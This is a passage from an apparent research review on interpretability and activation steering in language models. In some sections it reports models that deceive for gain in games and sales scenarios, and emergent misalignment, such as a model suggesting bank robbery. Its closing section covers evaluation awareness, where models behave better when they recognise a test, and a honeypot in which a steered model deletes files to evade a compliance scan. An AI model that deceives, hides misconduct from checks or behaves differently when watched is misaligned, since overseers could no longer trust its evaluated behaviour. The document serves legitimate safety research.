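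It is also unclear whether the circuit conceals information or only interprets the instruction to conceal it, since either would produce the same results. The search began at words like "hidden", so the hubs may represent the fact that the word is a secret. Without them, the model may answer as if the question were an ordinary one. Testing the hubs on prompts where the model has a reason to hide something, but no instruction to do so, would help to separate the two explanations.

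### The sentence that commits a model to deceiving

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied unprompted deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations where the model could gain by misleading someone. In a card game, the model could lie about the cards it had played. As a guide paid for each instruction, it could send an explorer the long way through a maze. The other three situations involved selling a used car with known defects, recommending investments on commission, and negotiating a salary. The rules of each situation determined whether an action counted as deceptive, so no human or model had to judge it.

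The researchers wanted to find the point, in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, at which the model becomes likely to deceive. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many of the endings were deceptive. They repeated this at successive sentences to track how the rate changed. If 20% of the endings are deceptive before a sentence and 60% after it, that sentence raised the rate by 40 points. They called any rise of more than 30 points a commitment. With 50 samples on each side, a 30-point rise is about three standard errors, so chance alone would seldom produce one.

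| Model | Deceptive cases with a commitment sentence | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 32 | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 64 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 128 | 8.3% |

When a commitment sentence existed, it came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive cases had none. The model may have been inclined to deceive from the start or have drifted towards deception gradually, and we can learn little about these cases from the circuit.

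People could generally recognise the commitment. They predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when shown the reasoning up to the sentence before it, and in 78.7% when the commitment was included. But the wording differed so much between situations that a word-based classifier trained on four situations reached an AUC of no more than 0.544 on the fifth. Classifiers based on how attention shifted from one sentence to the next reached 0.638 to 0.720, and combining attention with activations gave the best results, 0.70 to 0.76. These signals transfer to new situations, but they're too weak for reliable detection.

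To find the circuit, Merrill and Srivastava took the reasoning up to the commitment and compared two sentences the model had produced next, one deceptive and one honest. They measured the probability of the deceptive sentence and ranked the heads by attribution patching. They then used the card game to choose the smallest set of top-ranked heads that at least halved this probability when they replaced the heads' activations with those from the honest sentence. They kept this set fixed afterwards.

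Patching these heads lowered the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% on new examples from the card game, depending on the model, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the four other situations. Patching random sets of heads usually had an effect of less than 15%, but about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. To check whether any replacement activations would work, the researchers also tried some from unrelated deceptive sentences, but the honest activations worked better in every model. The circuit therefore transfers from lying about cards to hiding a car's defects, a harder test than most deception vectors have faced.

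The percentages refer to the average probability per token. If that average halves for a 20-token sentence, the whole sentence becomes about a million times less likely (2²⁰). Yet the model could still deceive in different words. To test behaviour directly, Merrill and Srivastava built a steering vector at the selected heads of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added it for the first 50 tokens after the cut. The rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They call this a lower bound on the effect, since the model could still turn to deception once the steering stopped. The measured effect is modest and comes from only ten starting points per situation. No evidence yet shows that the circuit controls the decision to deceive as strongly as it controls the probability of a particular sentence.

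The labels are also imperfect, because any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive. A guide that misreads the map therefore gets the same label as one that lengthens the route to raise its fee. The transfer result partly addresses this problem, because heads that affected only map-reading should not have affected the card game.

### Steering a few heads

Merrill and Srivastava used attention heads mainly to explain a behaviour, but other researchers have used them to make steering less damaging. A vector added to the residual stream affects everything downstream, whereas one added to a single head's output changes only what that head contributes.

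In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. They built difference-in-means vectors at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared their directions. In both models, the direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama), then changed little in later layers. This suggests that this attention layer writes most of the final trait signal.

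Since a layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads write, they could score each head by its contribution to the layer's trait vector v:

score of head i = (what head i adds to v) · v

The scores for all the heads add up to |v|². Suppose v is (3, 0, 4), so |v|² = 25, and three heads contribute (3, 0, 3), (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0). Their scores are 21, 7 and −3. The first head supplies 84% of the total, and the third slightly reduces it. In the real models, three heads scored high for all six traits.

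Izawa and colleagues compared steering at these three heads with steering in the usual places. They measured the average trait score, out of 100, that each method could reach while another model rated the text's coherence at 80 or more. The table shows the results for humour in Qwen and for the clearest exception, hallucination in Llama.

| Where the researchers added the vector | Humour, Qwen | Hallucination, Llama |
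|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Selected heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 25.9 |

Steering at the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and nine of 12 in Llama. Llama's three exceptions were the attempts to increase the harmful traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour is more than a matter of style and involves other parts of the model. The usual benchmarks would not have shown the benefit of steering at heads. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent.

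They also set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero while a prompt asked for the trait. In Qwen, trait scores dropped sharply as they removed heads from layer 20 and then from two other layers, but the text stayed coherent. Removing random heads did not cause such a drop.

This is good evidence that the three heads carry the traits, but they don't isolate any one trait. The same heads carry evil, humour and helplessness, so they seem to transmit style in general, while the vector determines which style. If the vector is confounded, sending it through these heads won't correct it. The vectors here came from contrasting instructions, so they may still include the effects of wording and role-playing. In the two larger models tested, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, such heads were spread over several layers, so the three-head result may be particular to small models.

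### Steering single neurons

The MLP offers a finer unit. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation hⱼ, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector wⱼ:

MLP output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

So a neuron is already a steering vector, wⱼ, whose strength depends on the context. Several results from late 2026 have weakened the usual objection to neurons, which is that many of them respond to unrelated things.

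In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it contributes "John" to the output both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

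In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. Weak activations seem to matter little. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from another Qwen model, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

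*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful for control. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the text that activates them and by what they add to the output, then steered the model with those neurons' output vectors. These worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

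Matching trained vectors is a strong result for neurons, because using them requires no contrast pairs and so avoids any confound in those pairs. The risk is that someone has to choose the neuron from a description, and Anthropic's 29 features showed how much a feature's effects can differ from its label. Choosing neurons by their output should reduce that risk. A neuron's vector also comes from the model itself, which partly answers Hewitt's question about what makes a direction natural, although adding it in a context where the neuron would normally be inactive is still artificial.

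### An edit that makes a model repeat itself less

In November 2026, an AI model made an edit of this kind to another model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths by changing its weights (the numbers learned in training) without further training. The small model tends to repeat the same few lines endlessly, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

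Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference-in-means, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u for looping. It then changed the output vectors of neurons in layers 15 and 19:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

Setting α = 1 removes the part of each vector that points along u, so those neurons no longer push the model towards looping. Setting α = 6 reverses that part and makes it five times as large. Astra tried several versions on practice problems.

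| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final version changed only 0.016% of the model's weights, those of the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most strongly along u in looping text. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. The model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

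Takehi and colleagues present this as a sign that language models can read and write weights directly. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. For example, suppose the edited neurons normally add +2 along u at one token and +0.1 at another. With α = 6, they add −10 and −0.5 instead. The push against repetition is therefore strong where the model is looping and weak elsewhere, while an ordinary steering vector would push equally hard at both tokens. Astra's achievement was carrying out a known kind of research on its own, including choosing the examples and the random control.

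The choice of neurons mattered less than the direction. Barry chose the neurons by optimisation, aiming to push hard against u at looping tokens and barely at all at productive ones, while changing as few neurons as possible. The solution used eight neurons per layer instead of 64 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. ZhiW found that a direction from Astra's short invented texts worked substantially better than one from the small model's own output. The gap was smaller in Barry's tests, where a direction from the model's own output still reached 47.8%.

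This is one of the cleaner interventions in the literature, with a measured mechanism, a random control and transfer to a different kind of task. But repetition is an easy target because it is obvious and unwanted. The edit also adds no mathematical ability. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of test runs. With half the budget, its edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, so repeating the successful run might have produced a worse result. They also didn't check whether simpler remedies, such as changing how the model samples words, would have stopped the loops.

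### How far circuits can go

Circuit discovery always returns a circuit, because some components will have the largest effects even if none matters much. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The 28 rival pairs and the random heads are tests of this kind, but they compare parts of one trained model, so they can't show how good a circuit the same search would find in an untrained one.

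The circuits are also incomplete. The secrecy circuit has ten features and does not explain how the model composes its reply. The commitment circuit includes attention heads but no neurons, and it comes from cases where a single sentence was decisive, which were a minority in most of the models. Neither circuit would be enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from ambitious reverse engineering of models. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had shifted to solving specific safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. The team now favours work that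 could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misaligned intentions that it doesn't put into words. Lindsey explains that developers need interpretability to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and that reading models' written reasoning may catch fewer problems as they do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Cammarata is more hopeful about the original aim, and concludes from the work on neurons that networks may be far easier to understand than researchers had feared. But even when a model's neurons are legible, there can be far too many of them, interacting in too many ways, for anyone to explain the model fully. A full explanation may not be necessary for a single trait. The biography classifier became fairer after a person removed the right features, and Qwen got stuck in loops much less often after a change to 128 neurons.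 In both cases, however, the researchers could define the unwanted behaviour exactly, which is much harder to do for deception or sycophancy.

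## Sycophancy and other character traits

Sycophancy is hard to define exactly because a model can please its user by praising them, echoing their opinions or accepting their mistakes. The most widely used method for steering character traits still starts from a written definition. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, automates almost all the other steps, so a researcher supplies a trait's name and description and gets a steering vector back.

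### From a description to a vector

*Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes how to build a vector for the trait "evil", which the researchers described as clear, harmful intent towards others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 neutral questions, including one about how to treat animals. Half of the questions are for building the vector and half for testing it. The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.

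Next, a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. Researchers who use the method typically keep replies to the evil instruction only if they score at least 50, and replies to the opposite instruction only if they score below 50. This removes refusals and other replies in which the model ignored the instruction. It does not remove the effects of wording and role-playing, which also remain in other vectors built from instructions.

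The researchers then compute the difference in means for the remaining replies at every layer and choose a layer by trial. The best layer depends more on the model than on the trait. In the 53-trait study *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3 8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Anthropic focused on three traits in two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

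The vectors also predicted a model's behaviour to some extent before it replied. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the trait's vector. This projection had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with the trait score of the reply. However, the instructions in the prompts differed greatly, so a vector that detected only the instruction would also have predicted the scores well. It is harder to predict which of two replies to the same prompt will be more sycophantic.

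*Neural Transparency* (2025) repeated part of this test with other prompts. The trait level in the prompt explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the projection for traits such as empathy, formality and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (correlations of roughly 0.75 and 0.58). A monitor based on the hallucination vector would therefore be much less reliable than one based on the toxicity vector.

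Subtracting a trait's vector reduces the trait but also lowers MMLU scores, so the researchers looked for a way to intervene during training instead.

### Predicting and preventing changes from training

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways that are not obvious from the data. When the researchers trained models on wrong answers to maths problems, the models became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more. To predict such changes, they compared each training reply with the reply the model would have given to the same prompt:

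projection difference = average of (h_training reply − h_own reply)·u

Suppose a training reply has a projection of 5 on the sycophancy direction. If the model's own reply has a projection of 2, training on that reply pushes the model 3 units towards sycophancy. If the model's own reply already has a projection of 5, training doesn't push it any further, even though the training reply is just as sycophantic.

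Across eight training datasets, the trait increased more when the projection difference was larger. The method also worked on a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Models trained on the conversations with the highest projection differences for sycophancy became the most sycophantic, and the pattern held after another language model removed the openly sycophantic examples. Some of the flagged conversations would have been hard to spot by reading, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which scored high for hallucination.

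A researcher could discard such data, but it may also contain something the model needs to learn. Preventative steering keeps the data and adds the unwanted vector to the activations during training. This sounds like the opposite of what one should do, but it works because training changes the weights only as much as it must to reproduce the training replies. If those replies call for a shift of s along the trait's direction and the researcher already supplies α, then roughly

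shift the weights learn = s − α

When the researcher stops adding the vector after training, the model keeps only what it learned in its weights, which is almost nothing if α is close to s.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, the same team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the facts but made the model hallucinate more, perhaps because it processes new facts much like invented ones. The researchers then set the strength of each kind of steering so that hallucination returned to its original level.

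| Method | New facts answered correctly | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 6% | Original level |
| Fine-tuning | 93% | Raised |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector | 37% | Original level |
| Adding the vector during fine-tuning | 79% | Original level |

Preventative steering also left MMLU scores intact, while subtracting the vector afterwards lowered them.

The formula also implies that if the data requires no shift, s is 0 and the weights should learn −α, leaving the model with less of the trait than it started with. The follow-up found this effect with training on correct medical advice, which reduced sycophancy and hallucination scores from above zero to about zero. A lower hallucination score is not necessarily an improvement, because a model can also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer questions it could have got right. The only check on side effects was MMLU,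 which would not detect this because the model has to choose an answer.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

The model that became evil after training on bad maths is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. GPT-4o, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared models that had become misaligned through different datasets and found that they seemed to share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these models' directions were mostly above 0.8. Intervening on the direction from one model also suppressed misalignment in others.

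OpenAI researchers found something similar with a sparse autoencoder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent. They called the strongest "toxic persona". Subtracting these features reduced misalignment in several models trained on different kinds of bad advice. This result is more informative than the misalignment caused by adding the features, since the researchers had selected them for that effect.

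These directions probably exist before the harmful training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models, where steering a single feature made up to 62% of replies misaligned. They also searched for web documents that activate such features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant subspace in a model before it was misaligned, and included matched random controls. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that evil and sycophancy vectors extracted after 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining could steer the finished chat model, although the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

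But the shared direction may depend on the datasets having similar formats. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models and compared the directions.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
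| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Datasets written as ordinary conversation gave similar directions, but datasets written as code did not, even with the same content. In Olmo, ablating the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The experiment had no random direction for comparison, so we can't tell whether the increase is specific to that vector. Changing the format also roughly halved how much misalignment the training caused, so the directions from code may be noisier. Still, a universal misalignment direction should have stayed similar when the format changed.

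Within the advice format, models may share components as well as a direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each copy, they picked the five attention heads that moved the model furthest along its misalignment direction. Three heads appeared on all three lists. If the heads had been picked at random from the 368 available, the lists would almost never have shared even one. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

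| Training data | Misaligned replies | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir built all three directions from the same 50 pairs of replies, written by the medical model, so their overlap is less surprising. The replacement test is stronger evidence, although it used only nine prompts. The replies also stayed coherent, so the heads seem to contribute to misalignment in all three copies.

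### Is sycophancy one trait?

Using a single sycophancy vector assumes that flattery and agreement are parts of one trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a claim that is true. In sycophantic praise, the model compliments the user extravagantly, whether or not it agrees with them.

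The examples used sums and simple facts. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model might call the user brilliant and agree. The examples independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the model praised the user, and they included only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

They built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at every layer of Qwen3 30B. In the early layers, the vectors for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The model thus seems to represent agreement before it distinguishes between the two kinds. The praise vector's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

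They then steered with each vector and measured all three behaviours. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Vector | Qwen3 30B: target behaviour | Qwen3 30B: most affected other behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B: target behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B: most affected other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
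| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These figures are good evidence that praise is separate, but weaker evidence that there are two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers added the sycophantic-agreement vector and subtracted the genuine-agreement one. The results would have looked just as selective if both vectors had simply represented agreement in general. Adding such a vector would have increased agreement only with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would have reduced agreement mainly with true claims, since agreement with false ones was already near zero.

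Other tests in the same study avoid this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall substantially. Steering along the genuine-agreement vector still changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour. In longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors added similar numbers of reversals per conversation (0.14 and 0.10). Each vector still steered its own behaviour after Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the other behaviours' directions.

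It is less clear what distinguishes the two kinds of agreement inside the model. The model has just said something false when its agreement is sycophantic and something true when it is genuine, so the difference could largely be a truth direction. A vector that only made the model say false things would also make it contradict users who were right, which would reduce genuine agreement. Genuine agreement hardly fell, so the vector probably encodes more than falsehood. The researchers leave open how it relates to honesty and deception.

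Sycophantic agreement may itself have parts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared how a model gives in on facts with how it gives in on opinions. In the conversations they used, the model first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases. They built vectors and probes from the model's second reply.

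| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUC of the fact probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUC of the opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

All the probes scored above 0.9 on their own kind of sycophancy. Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in nearly the same way, while Llama mostly doesn't. The difference has some practical value. With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could lower Llama's sycophancy only to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling the replies. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they reached 9% and 7%, though a second strength to tune would help somewhat in any case.

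A single sycophancy vector may still work. If flattery lies along one dimension and false agreement along another, a vector averaged from examples of both will point between them, and adding it will increase both. But a developer who subtracts the vector and measures only flattery may not notice that the model still accepts users' mistakes, or that it has become reluctant to agree with users who are right.

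### Fifty-three traits

Because the method needs only a description, researchers can apply it to almost any trait. In July 2026, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reported on 53 traits drawn from psychotherapy, general personality, primary teaching and the work of AI agents. A trait counted as a default if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if the unsteered score was below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. The rest counted as resistant, including any for which the researchers could not collect usable examples.

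| Traits | Qwen3 8B: default / steerable / resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default / steerable / resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| AI agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Most of the default traits were ones a developer would want, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which therapist traits were desirable, and these judgements matched the split between default and other traits in 16 of 17 cases.

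The study concluded that steering barely moves a model's defaults partly because of the scale it used, on which a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. The unsteered score alone could predict about nine in ten of the labels. It would be better to subtract the vectors and test whether the model became less empathetic or patient, but the study only added them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no random-vector controls, so some of the gains could come from disrupting the model.

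The researchers could not extract an evil vector directly from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to play an evil character, which left no positive examples. They instead built the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. The average evil score rose to as much as 62, although the model's written reasoning sometimes flagged that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course. A failed extraction can therefore simply mean that the model refused to produce the examples needed.

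### Combining vectors and moving them to new tasks

A developer will usually want more than one trait at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work in which researchers combined personality vectors by arithmetic. The 53-trait study tested this more systematically by adding the vectors for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3 8B. The model showed both traits in 64 pairs, one trait suppressed the other in 67, and both fell sharply in the remaining 40, all of which combined two steerable traits. Since the researchers applied each vector at full strength, some of the losses may come from pushing the model too far rather than from a conflict between the traits.

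In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the persona-vector method to build 36 vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the layer and strength for each vector so that the text stayed coherent, but some vectors still had little effect. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone worked well in both models, while rhyme, screenplays and third-person narration worked badly. Adding the same vector throughout the text suits styles that affect every sentence better than it suits rhyme, which matters only at the end of a line.

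The vectors also transferred poorly to new tasks. The researchers built and tuned them on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them for writing summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, although the tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since the two settings used different judges and scales.

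Combining two vectors lowered each style's score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. Averaging the vectors weakens each one, but applying each at full strength in a different layer also lowered scores by 19 to 27 points. It also reduced coherence to below 50, when the researchers wanted at least 75. With four vectors at once, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles.

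### Generous words and generous moves

Most of these scores come from a judge model that reads the steered model's text, and a model can sound generous without giving anything away. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested whether steering also changes decisions by having Qwen2.5 7B play games with money. They built an altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas unrelated to the games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the vector. Its explanations also mentioned "utility" less and being "kind" more. This is good evidence of transfer, since the vector changed a decision in a setting unlike the one it came from.

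Subtracting the vector made the model give slightly less at first, but at higher strengths it began to offer more again. Selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the opposite of altruism, or the stronger subtraction may just have disrupted the model, since its replies also became less coherent. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism vector did, so the two vectors are at least partly distinct.

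In other games, the model's words did not match its actions. When the model had to compensate a player for an earlier loss, strong steering tripled its altruism rating but increased its payment by only half. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but send less money. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30, whereas the unsteered model was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and take the risk.

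Cautious trust is arguably a reasonable form of forgiveness, and the description the vector was based on mentioned restoring trust. But the judge was the same model that had filtered the examples used to build the vector, so it was likely to recognise the style it had selected. Anyone relying on its ratings would have concluded that the vector made the model more forgiving, although the other player in this game ended up with less.

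## Recognising that it is being tested

Researchers judge sycophancy, generosity and other traits by testing a model, but the results are only useful if the model behaves the same way outside tests. Many models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites this as an important limitation of its sabotage tests.

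Evaluators can write more realistic tests, but models can recognise text written by other models, so most of the easy ways to do this fail. Evaluators can instead find the direction in the model's activations that represents being in a test, subtract it, and see what the model does. This works only if the direction isolates awareness of being tested. If subtracting it also weakens the model's ethics, the steered model may do things that the ordinary model never would, which would make a safe model look dangerous.

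### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how the company tried this before releasing the model. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios, known as honeypots, designed to tempt a model to do something wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of its responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test.

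The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those whose activity had grown most on the honeypots and similar tests, but their activity had hardly changed on ordinary documents. The researchers then collected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested.

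| Source of the vectors | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Features that grew more active on the tests during training | 4 | "Fake or suspicious content", "Rationalism and AI safety" |
| Features found in other ways, such as by looking at replies that mention a test | 6 | "Fantasy / fiction", "Living in a simulation or dream" |
| Differences between two prompts | 4 | Fictional or real scenario, testing or conversation |

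Each vector in the last row came from a single contrast pair. For one of them, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the one at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

The researchers subtracted each of the 14 vectors at every token while the model worked through the honeypots. Every vector made the model mention testing less often, and some also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour was between 0 and 5% of scenarios for most vectors, and 8–9% at most. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same length. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

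In one honeypot, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them. When the researchers subtracted the vector for testing or conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model had not mentioned a test when it refused, so unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for misaligned replies, so the steering may simply have made it think less carefully.

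The effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Unsteered replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

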